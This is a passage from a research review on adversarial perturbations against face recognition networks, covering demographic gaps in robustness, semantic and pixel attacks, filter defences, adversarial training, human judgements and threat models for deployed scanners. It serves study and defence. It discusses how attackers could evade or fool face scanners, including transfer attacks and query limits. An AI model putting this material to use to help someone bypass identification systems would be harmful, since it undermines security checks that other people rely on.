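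The difference between clear and dark lenses may also help explain why eyeglasses ranked first. AdaFace missed 0.2% of matches with glasses and 19.1% with sunglasses, so hiding the eyes affects this network far more than adding a frame does. Goswami and colleagues also caused large losses by placing a black band over the eyes. Generated eyeglasses may sometimes have tinted lenses or distort the eyes, and a search would favour those cases.

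Ramesh and colleagues also varied AdaFace's size and training data separately. On faces with sunglasses, a 50-layer version missed 23.6% of matches, and a 100-layer version trained on the same data missed 19.1%. Another 100-layer version, trained on a different collection of similar size, missed 14.8%. Changing the training data made almost no difference for masks (24.8% and 24.3%). Better training data may therefore help with sunglasses but not with masks. ArcFace's poor results may also be partly due to its size, because the version tested had only 34 layers.

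### Differences between groups

The averages hide large differences between groups. The next table shows the percentage of missed matches on the two most robust systems.

| Group | Sunglasses, Rekognition | Sunglasses, AdaFace | Mask, Rekognition | Mask, AdaFace | Thick beard, AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian women | 29.3 | 48.0 | 18.7 | 52.8 | 54.0 |
| East Asian men | 24.0 | 39.2 | 13.3 | 32.9 | 32.4 |
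| White women | 2.7 | 21.3 | 14.7 | 25.7 | 39.2 |
| White men | 2.7 | 9.3 | 2.7 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| Indian women | 2.7 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 25.3 | 17.3 |
| Indian men | 2.7 | 2.7 | 15.8 | 21.1 | 1.3 |
| Black women | 4.0 | 15.1 | 8.0 | 26.0 | 28.4 |
| Black men | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

Most cells are based on 75 pairs, so each pair accounts for 1.3 percentage points, and a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The figures for masks on Indian men are apparently based on only 19 pairs, because most of those edits failed the checks. The gap between East Asian women and Black men is far too large to be chance. On AdaFace, women also had more missed matches than men of the same ethnicity for all three attributes. Shoulder-length hair had the opposite effect, causing Rekognition to miss 28.0% of matches for East Asian men and 12.0% for East Asian women.

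Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the networks use different parts of the face to recognise men and women, which would explain why beards harm recognition more on women's faces. Bearded women are also very rare in training photographs, and a beard could make the network represent a woman's face more like a man's. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

It is also unclear how much of the difference between groups comes from the networks. The checks established that an edit was present but not how strong it was, so one group's masks may cover more of the face. When the team ran ArcFace on the smiling faces in CausalFaces, an older collection of generated faces, the share of missed matches was highest for Black women (50.3%) and lowest for White men (23.0%). In CounterFace, it was highest for East Asian women (25.3%), while Black women were at 9.3%. The ranking of the groups thus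 differed between the two collections, although the network and threshold were the same.

The results also omit each group's rate of false matches, which matters for fairness too. All the counterfactual pairs are genuine, so they can only produce missed matches, and the team pooled impostor pairs from all groups to set one threshold per system. A group with many missed matches could have either few or many false matches.

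### The direction in which an attribute moves the embedding

A count of missed matches depends on the threshold and the size of the edit. Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, proposed a measure that needs neither. They change an attribute very slightly in many images of one person and record the direction in which each embedding moves. If the network represents age consistently, for example, ageing should move neighbouring embeddings in similar directions. If it has learned to ignore age, any remaining movement should be disordered.

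The measure, which they call invariance energy, is the average of

$$1 - v(e) \cdot v(e')$$

over pairs of embeddings $e$ and $e'$ of the same person that lie close together. Here $v(e)$ is the direction of movement at $e$, scaled to length one. The energy is 0 if all the directions agree, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 1 if they are at right angles on average. A higher energy means greater invariance.

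To test the idea, Leroy and colleagues trained a small network to sort points described by six numbers, only two of which were useful. The four useless numbers had clearly higher energy. The team then used a generator to make more than 120,000 images of 40 artificial people, varying eight attributes but not eyeglasses. ArcFace, AdaFace and FaceNet were least invariant to head angle and age, and most invariant to simple image properties such as contrast and illumination. FaceNet was less invariant to every attribute than the other two models.

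The best support for the measure comes from fine-tuning copies of ArcFace and AdaFace, each on faces that varied in only one attribute. For each attribute, the energy was highest in the copy fine-tuned on variations of that attribute, as expected if the measure tracks invariance.

Scaling every movement to length one makes attributes comparable but discards how far the embedding moved. An attribute that shifted every embedding by a tiny amount in the same direction would have an energy of 0, even though it never affected a match. Large but erratic movements would look like invariance. This may be why the results for lighting seem to conflict. ArcFace was highly invariant to illumination by this measure, yet in the test by Ramesh and colleagues it missed between 52% and 79% of CausalFaces pairs with altered lighting, depending on the group. The lighting changes in that test may also have been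 much harsher. Energy can show which attributes a network represents in an orderly way, but missed matches have to be measured separately.

Leroy and colleagues also examined photographs of 1,965 celebrities, and their findings are relevant to the results for beards. In five networks, the attributes that most influenced how different people's embeddings were arranged tended to be those that stay constant across one person's photographs, such as gender. The training loss doesn't require this arrangement. Male and female faces formed visibly separate regions in FaceNet and ArcFace, so an edit that makes a woman look more masculine could plausibly move her embedding a long way.

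### Distance from a wrong answer

Two groups can have the same error rate on ordinary images but very different robustness, because the error rate depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls, not on how far away it is. Suppose a system has a threshold of 0.28, and every genuine pair scores 0.60 in one group and 0.40 in another. The system misses no genuine matches in either group. A perturbation that lowers every score by 0.15 leaves the first group at 0.45, still a match, and the second at 0.25, a miss.

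Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, turned this into a fairness test for classifiers. Let $d(x)$ be the smallest change to image $x$ that alters the classifier's answer, in other words the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. For a group $P$ and a budget $\tau$, they compute

$$I_P(\tau) = \frac{\text{faces in } P \text{ classified correctly with } d(x) > \tau}{\text{all faces in } P}$$

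A group whose curve falls quickly as $\tau$ grows has many faces close to the boundary. In a made-up example, two classifiers both label every point correctly. Within the same budget, an attacker could change the first classifier's answer for 70% of one group and 30% of the other, but the second classifier's answer for 30% of both groups. So the data doesn't have to lead to a gap in robustness, and removing the gap doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

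For deep networks, the team used adversarial searches to find an upper bound on this distance and randomized smoothing to find a lower bound, although the lower bound again applies only to the smoothed classifier. For simple linear classifiers, where the team could calculate the distance exactly, the searches gave the correct answer about whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 83% of cases, and smoothing did so in 67%.

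In every tested network that predicts a person's age group from a photograph, predictions tended to be less robust for Black faces than for others, and more robust for Asian faces. In one example, a perturbation changed the predicted age group of a Black woman, while one of the same size left the prediction for a White man unchanged.

However, the score behind these comparisons mixes robustness with accuracy. It compares the area under one group's $I_P$ curve with that of the others, and at a budget of zero, $I_P$ is the group's accuracy. If a classifier correctly classified 90% of one group and 60% of another, the second group's area would be a third smaller even if the correctly classified faces were equally far from the boundary in both groups. Counting only the correctly classified faces, as the paper does in its formal definition of the bias, would avoid this.

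Age prediction is also a different task from recognition, so a network that is fragile when predicting age may be robust when comparing faces. The same test would be easy to run on a recognition network, because Yang and colleagues already find the smallest perturbation that changes the decision for each pair of faces. A researcher would only have to compare those values between groups.

### Noise in commercial services

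In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) audited three commercial services that predicted gender, age and smiling: Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++. They called the audit adversarial, but they altered the images with ordinary image-editor filters rather than perturbations computed against the services. One collection contained 1,600 small photographs of 80 Black and White celebrities. On the original images, the gap in gender accuracy between the best and worst groups was at most 2.5 percentage points on any service. Heavy colour noise widened Microsoft's gap from 1 point to 36.25, with the highest accuracy for White women and the lowest for Black men and women.

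This figure probably reflects failures to detect faces more than failures to classify them. Microsoft's service detected a face in 1,590 of the original images but in only 683 of the noisy ones, and the accuracy figures appear to include undetected faces as errors. The gap for smiling rose almost as much, from 4.5 points to 33.75, as expected if the service had missed many of the same faces. With a milder filter, which shuffled nearby pixels, the service still detected 1,552 faces, and the gender gap rose to only 6.5 points.

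A test by Jaiswal and colleagues avoids the problem of detection. They applied a filter that imitates newspaper print to 597 high-quality portraits, and Amazon's service still found every face. Its largest gap in gender-classification accuracy rose from 7.7 to 71.8 points, between White women and Black men. This may mainly reflect a difference between women and men, since a classifier that defaults to "female" when its confidence is low would misclassify most men but few women. In a smaller set of portraits of multiracial Americans, the same filter left Amazon's accuracy about 64 points lower for men than for women. Face++ was instead less accurate for women.

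These results describe the services in 2021. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw gender and age prediction from Azure Face. Rekognition and Face++ still offered face comparison when Ramesh and colleagues tested them, but those scores come from a different task. Services can also change without notice. On the unaltered celebrity photographs, Jaiswal and colleagues found that age-prediction accuracy had dropped by 17 points for Amazon and 21 points for Microsoft since an audit published in 2020.

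A recognition system can't match a face it fails to find, so gaps in detection also matter. Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, applied 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as blur, snow and sensor noise, each at five strengths, to about 67,000 images. They ran three commercial and three academic detectors on the corrupted images and measured how much the box around each face differed from the box on the clean image.

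In 19 of 24 combinations of detector and image collection, the boxes changed more for masculine-looking people, although earlier audits of face analysis had led the researchers to expect the reverse. The boxes changed more for older people than for middle-aged people in every combination. In the one collection with labels for skin type, they changed more for darker-skinned people on all six detectors, but this difference disappeared in dim light. The measure penalises small shifts of the box as well as missed faces. A system that aligns the face by its landmarks can correct some of those shifts, so the gap in recognition may be much smaller than the gap in box accuracy.

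## What a successful perturbation does and does not show

A change that fools a network does not prove that the network normally relies on whatever changed, though most of the diagnoses described so far depend on that inference. For example, if adding glasses breaks a match, this could suggest that the network relies on the eye area or on the glasses themselves. But a network may respond strongly to a property that hardly affects its decisions on ordinary photographs. The edit may also have changed something besides the glasses, or made the face look like someone else's.

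### Sensitivity and reliance

A network is sensitive to a property if changing that property changes the similarity score. It relies on the property if its decisions on ordinary photographs depend on it. To see how the two can differ, suppose that the score is roughly a weighted sum of features:

$$s \approx \sum_i w_i f_i$$

The weight $w_i$ gives the network's sensitivity to feature $f_i$. The feature's importance in practice also depends on how much it varies between ordinary photographs, which its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ measures. Typical variation in the feature changes the score by about $w_i\sigma_i$.

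If a faint skin pattern has a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.005, and jaw width has a weight of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then in ordinary photographs the pattern typically moves the score by 0.01 and jaw width moves it by 0.10. A search that is allowed to change either feature by 0.1 can lower the score by 0.20 through the pattern, but only by 0.02 through the jaw. It will therefore change the pattern, although jaw width typically moves the score ten times as much in ordinary photographs.

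A network can also rely heavily on eyes yet barely respond when one of them is covered, because it can still use the other.

Researchers can be more certain why a perturbation succeeded when they created the weakness themselves, as Ruiz and colleagues did by leaving some head angles out of the training data. With an ordinary network, they have to rule out other explanations.

### Patterns that people can't see

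A successful perturbation may have changed a feature that people would recognise, such as the shape of the nose. It may instead have changed a pattern that people can't see but that helps to identify faces in ordinary photographs. Or it may have produced an image unlike any real face. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) summarises the idea behind this third possibility, which is that a network's decision boundary can extend beyond the range of real data while staying close to real images. A small change can then move an image outside that range and change the network's answer, which reveals little about how the network handles ordinary photographs.

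The best evidence for invisible but useful patterns comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. For a task with two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, they call a feature $f$ useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if it still tends to agree after the most harmful perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

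$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0$$

If $y \cdot f$ averages 0.3 on ordinary images and a perturbation can always lower it by 0.5, the average under perturbation is −0.2. The feature helps on ordinary images, but an adversarial search can make it point to the wrong answer. Ordinary training rewards useful features, whether or not they are robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn from such features alone, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a class at random, computed a small perturbation that made a standard network predict that class, and relabelled the image with it. An image that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

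If the perturbations had been meaningless noise, the new network should have been right about 10% of the time. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally. A little of that accuracy may have come from recognisable features that leaked into the perturbations. In a harder version of the experiment, each class always received the same wrong label, so the visible features consistently matched a wrong label, but the new network was still right 43.7% of the time.

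The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to classify them. The experiment doesn't show how much a normally trained network relies on these patterns when clearer features are available. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that not every perturbation contains such patterns. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fooled a network, but a new network trained on the perturbed images couldn't classify ordinary ones.

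These experiments used photographs of objects and animals, but a similar test could use faces. A researcher could perturb faces towards other identities, relabel them with those identities, train a new network on them, and check whether it can match unaltered photographs of people who were not in its training data. If it can, the perturbations contain information about identity, even if they look like noise.

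*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of the invisible patterns that networks respond to are small parts of patterns that people recognise, while others are artefacts of the dataset. In a collection of faces, an artefact could be the noise of a particular camera, if many photographs of one person came from the same event. A network that responds to an invisible pattern may therefore be using part of the face, such as tiny edges within an eyebrow, or it may be using something unrelated to the face, such as camera noise.

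### Shapes that appear when perturbations are averaged

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) averaged perturbations from many networks and found recognisable shapes. They took 200 photographs from 20 classes, such as sharks and teapots, and made ten slightly noisy copies of each. They then computed a perturbation for every copy with each of 270 different networks, which gave 2,700 perturbations to average for each photograph. Averaging should largely cancel noise specific to one network and keep what the networks have in common.

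The averaged perturbations often looked like a faint negative of the object. People who saw only a perturbation picked the right class out of 20 in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. A network that was not used to make the perturbations picked the right class in 56.0% of cases, but in only 5.5% when the perturbations came from a single network.

The recognisable part of the perturbation also reduced accuracy more than the rest did. Four test networks correctly classified 81.8% of the original photographs. When Menn and colleagues kept only the part of the averaged perturbation on the object, accuracy fell to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. When they kept only the part on the background, which covered a slightly larger area, accuracy fell to between 61% and 69%.

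This may partly explain the relabelling experiment, because a new network could have learned from faint but recognisable shapes in the perturbations. The two explanations are therefore compatible.

Menn and colleagues did not test face recognition, and their method may be less informative there. An aligned face fills most of its crop, so the averaged perturbation might only be a faint negative of the whole face, which wouldn't show whether a match depended on the eyes or the jaw. Averaging also removes whatever is specific to one network, which is often what a diagnosis is meant to find.

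### Using filters to detect hidden noise

A semantic edit is supposed to avoid these ambiguities by changing something visible, such as age or pose. But an image generator can also add subtle pixel patterns. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues tested for this in *STYLEAT* (September 2026) by comparing two attacks on seven face recognition networks.

They built the first attack, BoundStyle, themselves. It finds the latent code $l$ from which a generator called StyleGAN3 reproduces a photograph, then searches for a change to the code that makes the face match a reference photograph $x_r$ less well:

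$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \beta}\; s\big(G(l + \delta),\, x_r\big)$$

Here $G$ is the generator and $\beta$ is the budget. The search by Pérez and colleagues could adjust only five attributes, whereas BoundStyle can move the code in any direction, so it has more room to introduce unintended changes.

Le and Carlsson (2025) introduced the second attack in *DiffPrivate* to protect people's photographs from unwanted recognition. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. One version edits visible attributes. The other makes less visible changes, and its stated aim is to create images with "hidden features that do not match their visual representation". Shapira and colleagues appear to have used this second version, with an added limit on the size of the change. They treat it as a semantic attack, even though its design includes hidden changes.

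Filters help to separate visible edits from hidden noise. JPEG compression and blurring remove fine detail, but a face edited to look 20 years older will still look older afterwards. If a filter restores the match, the failure probably depended on fine detail. Shapira and colleagues computed the BoundStyle and DiffPrivate attacks without accounting for the filters, then filtered the resulting images. On one network, the filters raised accuracy by at most 6.0 percentage points against BoundStyle but by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate. On another, the best filter raised accuracy from 38.0% to 69.9% against DiffPrivate at its highest budget.

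DiffPure adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. In tests, it raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6.0 points against BoundStyle.

The filter test also has weaknesses. Wrinkles and stubble are fine detail too, so a blur can undo part of a visible edit. A smooth change that means nothing to people can also survive compression. DiffPrivate stopped searching as soon as the network was fooled, while Shapira and colleagues mention no such rule for BoundStyle. Many DiffPrivate scores may therefore have been just below the threshold, where almost any disturbance could restore the match. Comparing scores before and after filtering, instead of only counting matches, would show how much this matters.

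Le and Carlsson found their attack much harder to undo. In their test, 97% of images from one collection and 91% from another remained protected after JPEG compression. DiffPure weakened the attack more, leaving 35% of images protected. They did not impose the same limit on the size of the change as the later study. Their threshold also accepted only one in 1,000 impostor pairs, compared with one in 100 in the later study, so a filter had to raise the score further to restore a match.

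Other evidence for hidden noise doesn't depend on filters. Shapira and colleagues split the changes in each image into coarse and fine patterns, and found that DiffPrivate's changes contained more fine detail than BoundStyle's. Over 90% of the energy in BoundStyle's changes lay within about 15 units of the lowest frequency, compared with about 30 for DiffPrivate. Energy measures the size of a change, not its effect on the network, so a weak fine pattern in BoundStyle's changes could still affect the network. The main directions of BoundStyle's edits looked like ageing, rejuvenation, a turn of the head, and changes in lighting and face shape, but the team judged this by eye from the clearest examples. They found no clear sign of hidden noise in BoundStyle, but they didn't show that there is none.

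### Training the weakness away

Another way to investigate a weakness is to train the network on perturbed images with correct labels, which is called adversarial training, and then search again. Shapira and colleagues applied their version, StyleAT, to two networks, ResNet and RepVGG. They trained on unedited faces, faces edited with a fast form of BoundStyle, and edited faces with added pixel perturbations. The training did not include DiffPrivate images.

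The introduction to their paper gives gains in robust accuracy of up to 28.6 points against BoundStyle and 46.3 points against DiffPrivate. The detailed results give different maximums, depending on which network the attack targeted:

| Attack computed on | Largest gain against BoundStyle | Largest gain against DiffPrivate |
|---|---|---|
| The original network | 33.3 | 50.9 |
| The retrained network | 15.3 | 20.9 |

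The first row shows that many old perturbations stopped working. The second row is a better test of whether the weakness is gone, because the search could look for new perturbations. It found many, so training reduced the weakness but did not remove it. At BoundStyle's highest budget, RepVGG's accuracy on LFW rose only from 40.5% to 54.3%. On a second collection, VGG-Face, ResNet's accuracy barely changed, from 34.6% to 35.3%.

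Accuracy on unedited photographs stayed above 99%, which suggests that ordinary recognition did not depend on the sensitivity the networks lost. But the networks were already almost perfect on these 372 genuine pairs at a lenient threshold, so this test might not detect a decline. The team also didn't test edited impostor pairs, so it can't rule out that the retrained networks became more likely to match strangers who look alike.

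Training can also show whether two attacks exploit the same weakness. At DiffPrivate's highest budget, training without the pixel perturbations raised ResNet's accuracy on LFW from 33.8% to 38.0%, and training with them raised it to 47.2%. Against BoundStyle, including them changed accuracy by only about one point in either direction. An older defence that trains on adversarial patches improved accuracy by up to 16.7 points against DiffPrivate but mostly lowered it against BoundStyle. These results suggest that DiffPrivate depends partly on pixel noise and that BoundStyle depends on it much less.

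### Whether people still see the same person

A failed match is an error only if the edited face still shows the same person. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people to judge pairs of photographs, some of which included one edited image. The next table compares the share of genuine pairs that people recognised with the average for the seven original networks. The network figures combine the published results for all 372 pairs.

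| Images | Networks (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99 | about 85 |
| BoundStyle, budget 1 | 88 | 65 |
| BoundStyle, budget 2 | 68 | 48 |
| BoundStyle, budget 3 | 42 | 33 |
| DiffPrivate, budget 2 | 85 | 70 |
| DiffPrivate, budget 4 | 56 | 55 |
| DiffPrivate, budget 6 | 27 | 47 |

At every BoundStyle budget, the networks recognised more of the edited faces than people did. At the highest budget, people answered two thirds of the time that the photographs showed different people, so many of the networks' failures may have been reasonable. Shapira and colleagues describe this budget as a stress test rather than a realistic setting.

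The pattern reverses for DiffPrivate's largest changes, where people recognised 47% of pairs and the networks only 27%. Noise in the attack that affects networks more than people would produce this gap. The comparison is rough because people also made many mistakes on unedited pairs, and each network was tested on edits designed to fool that specific network.

The study also found that BoundStyle images made for one network often worked against the others, and did so more often than DiffPrivate images. This could mean that the networks share a weakness to visible edits, or that the edits made people look like someone else, in which case every good network should reject the match.

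A better measure would count only the edits that people accept:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{edited pairs that people match but the network rejects}}{\text{edited pairs that people match}}$$

This requires human judgements for individual pairs, and Shapira and colleagues report only averages for each budget.

Asking people whether an image looks altered is no substitute. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) asked people this about four attacks that add pixel noise. At its highest budget, the Bandits attack fooled a FaceNet-style network on 99.8% of pairs, and people judged correctly whether images had been altered only 54% of the time, close to guessing. At the same budget, they were right 97% of the time for the Square attack. No attack succeeded every time without people noticing.

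The size of the change was a poor predictor of what people noticed. People judged NES images with an average change of 5.4 correctly 64% of the time, but Bandits images with a larger average change of 6.7 only 54% of the time. Each figure comes from 100 images, so small differences may be chance. More importantly, whether people notice an alteration doesn't show whether the face still looks like the same person, since a grainy photograph can obviously show the same person and a seamless edit can show someone else.

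### Whether people and networks respond to the same patterns

If people responded to adversarial patterns much as networks do, their impressions could help explain a network's errors. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess which label a network had given to strange or altered images. For 48 patterns that networks classify as familiar objects, people chose the network's label over a random alternative 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were available, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

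Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the results in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found that the 88% figure made the agreement look stronger than it was. Someone who agreed with the network on two of the 48 images counted as above chance. Average agreement was about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and nobody agreed with the network on even half the images.

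The choice of labels also mattered. The network had labelled an orange curve "volcano", which is easy to guess if the alternatives are unrelated to the picture. When Dujmović and colleagues offered alternatives with similar visible features, such as a table lamp, people's agreement with the network on ten images fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. The network was over 99% confident in every label. People seem to have made educated guesses from colours and shapes that, to them, fit more than one object.

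Most of those images were patterns, but Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested subtly altered photographs in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. One version contained a perturbation that pushed neural networks towards "cat". In one experiment, the other contained the same perturbation flipped left to right, which kept its size but broke its alignment with the picture. Across three experiments, people chose the version perturbed towards the category in the question roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

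These findings are compatible because people can be slightly sensitive to a pattern that completely changes a network's answer. A forced choice between two nearly identical pictures is designed to reveal that sensitivity, but it doesn't show that people rely on the pattern when they look at an ordinary photograph.

The closest evidence on faces is a 2020 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, as described by Veerabadran and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues altered images using a network fitted to face-selective neurons in macaques, and both people and monkeys responded as predicted. But the alterations were easy to see, and one example made a human face register as a monkey, which is far from the task of telling two people apart. A human viewer's impression of a perturbation is therefore useful for forming hypotheses about a face network, but not for testing them.

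### Controls for a diagnosis

Suppose a search through a generator breaks many matches by adding glasses, and a researcher wants to know whether the network relies on glasses. The following controls would test that claim:

1. **Generator control.** Pass each photograph through the generator without editing it. If the match already fails, the generator has damaged the face.
2. **Identity control.** Ask people who don't know the network's answers whether the edited pairs show the same person, and include unedited pairs and pairs of different people. Calculate the network's error rate only on edits that people accept.
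3. **Noise control.** Filter both the edited and unedited images, and compare their scores. A large recovery only for the edited images points to hidden noise or fine detail.
4. **Size control.** Make other edits of similar size, such as random changes to the latent code. For pixel perturbations, flip the pattern. If these break as many matches, the glasses are not special.
5. **Location control.** Add the frames without tinting the lenses or altering the eyes, then cover the same area with something else. This helps to separate a response to glasses from the loss of information about the eyes. The inpainting game of Williford and colleagues uses a related idea.
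6. **Reliance test.** Compare real photographs of people with and without glasses, with pose and lighting as similar as possible. Then test pairs of different people. If the network treats glasses as evidence of identity, two strangers should score higher when both wear similar frames than when only one does.

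## How diagnosing a model differs from attacking a system in use

An attacker trying to get past a face scanner doesn't need most of these controls. If a pair of glasses makes the scanner accept the wrong person, the attacker doesn't care whether the frames, the hidden eyes or some invisible noise caused the error, but a researcher who can't tell these causes apart has learned very little. Both may use the same search to find the glasses, though almost all the rest of their work differs.

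| | Diagnosing a model | Attacking a system in use |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which parts or properties of a face change the score, and why? | What will make this system give the wrong answer? |
| Access | Often white-box, to a published network | Usually black-box, sometimes without the scores |
| Limits on the change | A budget that keeps the person recognisable and the results comparable | Whatever the attacker can wear, show or upload without raising suspicion |
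| Success | An explanation that survives controls | A wrong decision that benefits the attacker |
| Cases needed | Many faces, including those on which the search fails | Often one |
| Consent | The researcher runs a private copy or has permission to test | The operator has not agreed |

### Patterns and single successes

If each attempt to impersonate someone has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of getting in at least once. A researcher who tests 100 faces and finds two failures knows only that the true rate is probably between 0.2% and 7%, and two failures are too few to show what they have in common.

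The other 98 faces are still useful to the researcher. The best evidence that ArcFace and FaceNet are not very sensitive to smiling came from searches that were allowed to change smiles a lot but changed them only a little. An attacker would have moved on to something else. But a failed search is informative only if the search was good. When Pérez and colleagues ran two searches on the same faces, one missed hundreds of edits that the other found.

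Some attackers need a change that works reliably. A person who wants to walk past a surveillance camera unrecognized, for example, has to avoid a match in every frame. If a disguise works on 90% of frames and the system checks 30 of them, the chance of avoiding a match in all 30 is about 4%, assuming the frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chance is probably higher.

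Diagnosis and attack differ more clearly in consent than in access, since an audit can also use ordinary queries, as Jaiswal and colleagues did with commercial services. The operator's consent matters, but so does that of the people whose faces are used. Kilany and Mahfouz point out that face images are much easier to collect online than fingerprints or iris scans. This also makes it easy for researchers to test on people who never agreed to take part. Testing with simulated faces largely avoids this problem.

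### Threat models

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Changing a photograph so that a trained network gives a wrong answer is an evasion attack, which requires control over the input. A poisoning attack instead corrupts the training data or the model.

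By this account, researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against the worst case and to evaluate defences. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical, because they need only the access ordinary users have. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, since the attacker might know a network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers) but not its weights.

*FACESEC* (2021) shows how much these assumptions affect the result. Tong, Chen and colleagues tested five face networks with faint noise over the whole image and with strong changes confined to eyeglass frames, stickers or a face mask. They added both to image files, not to real faces. To find out which knowledge helps an attacker most, they computed the perturbations on stand-in networks that shared the target's training data, its architecture or neither.

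The table gives the percentage of attempts that made two of the networks misidentify a person. The last column is white-box access.

| Network and perturbation | Neither known | Training data known | Architecture known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, noise | 83 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| FaceNet, stickers | 1 | 1 | 92 | 100 |
| FaceNet, face mask | 30 | 42 | 83 | 100 |
| ArcFace (50 layers), noise | 87 | 90 | 81 | 99 |
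| ArcFace (50 layers), stickers | 0 | 1 | 14 | 94 |
| ArcFace (50 layers), face mask | 29 | 36 | 67 | 99 |

Knowing the architecture helped more than knowing the training data in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and perturbation. The exception was noise on the 50-layer ArcFace network.

The experiment probably exaggerates the difference. The attacker who lacked the training data still had other photographs of the same 100 people, from the same collection. The team also built each target by adding a final layer to a published, pretrained network. If they built the stand-ins the same way, an attacker who knew the architecture also started from the same pretrained weights. A company that trains its own network from scratch may therefore gain less from keeping its architecture secret than these figures suggest.

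Those results are for closed-set systems, which can only identify people from their training data. Open-set systems compare embeddings, so they can also identify new people, as most current systems must. Tong and colleagues concluded that open-set systems are more vulnerable. When the attacker knew neither the architecture nor the training data, stickers succeeded on 5% of faces with a closed-set version of VGG-Face and on 56% with the open-set version. Eyeglass frames succeeded on 13% with closed-set FaceNet and on 54% with open-set FaceNet. Noise succeeded less often on the open-set versions. Its success rate fell from 40% to 26% on VGG-Face and from 83% to 55% on FaceNet.

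The two kinds of test also define failure differently, since only the open-set systems compare a score with a threshold. That threshold accepted one in 1,000 impostor pairs, and the success rates include any pairs that the network would have missed without a perturbation. Covering part of the face must also have caused some of the failures, as ordinary masks did in the tests by Ramesh and colleagues. The comparison therefore shows that open-set systems missed more matches when something covered part of the face, but it doesn't establish a general vulnerability to attack.

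In another test, more useful for diagnosis, the team used white-box access to search for one perturbation that would work on 20 faces at once. Shared mask patterns succeeded on 56% to 91% of faces, depending on the network, and shared noise on only 3% to 21%. A shared pattern can't depend on the peculiarities of one photograph, so it is better evidence of a general weakness than 20 separate perturbations.

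### From a bare network to a deployed system

A white-box search usually starts with an image file of an aligned face. In a deployed system, a camera must first record the face, and the sensor, lighting and distance all alter fine patterns. Detection and alignment then change the image again.

*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) measures how much detection and alignment matter for perturbations that people add to their own photographs to avoid recognition. Developers of such tools report protecting more than 90% of images against networks they had no access to. But the paper found that methods published since 2022 had fed the network the whole photograph or a detector's box, without the usual alignment. When the same files went through realistic detection, alignment and cropping, a standard method lost 56% of its effect and another lost 7%.

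The loss came from resampling, in which software recalculates pixel values as it rotates and scales an image, rather than from parts of the perturbation falling outside the crop. Methods that account for alignment largely avoid this loss, so alignment is not a dependable defence. The result mainly shows that testing on the wrong input can give a very inaccurate estimate of a perturbation's effect, and that the size of the error varies by method.

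Many systems that control entry also check for liveness, meaning that a real person, not a photograph, screen or mask, is in front of the camera. A perturbation that works perfectly on an image file won't help an impostor if the system rejects the printout. Surveillance cameras usually have no such check, because the people they record aren't presenting themselves to be identified.

The attacker may not know the threshold either, and its effect depends on the goal. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and evasion easier.

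Query limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, locking the system after five failures cuts the attacker's overall chance from 64% to about 10%. Query limits also obstruct black-box searches. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is still far too many for a phone that locks after a few failures, but it may be feasible with an online service that charges by the query. An attacker can also search on a stand-in network, which has no query limit, though the result may not transfer to the target system.

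For an impostor facing a camera, the chance that a single attempt succeeds is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(C) \times P(L \mid C) \times P(M \mid C, L)$$

Here $C$ means that the perturbation survives the camera, detection and alignment, $L$ means that it passes the liveness check, and $M$ means that the score then exceeds the threshold. If the three probabilities were 50%, 20% and 30%, their product would be 3%. A white-box search on an aligned image file skips the first two factors and measures the third under ideal conditions. The search could succeed every time against the network alone while the risk to the system in use remained small.

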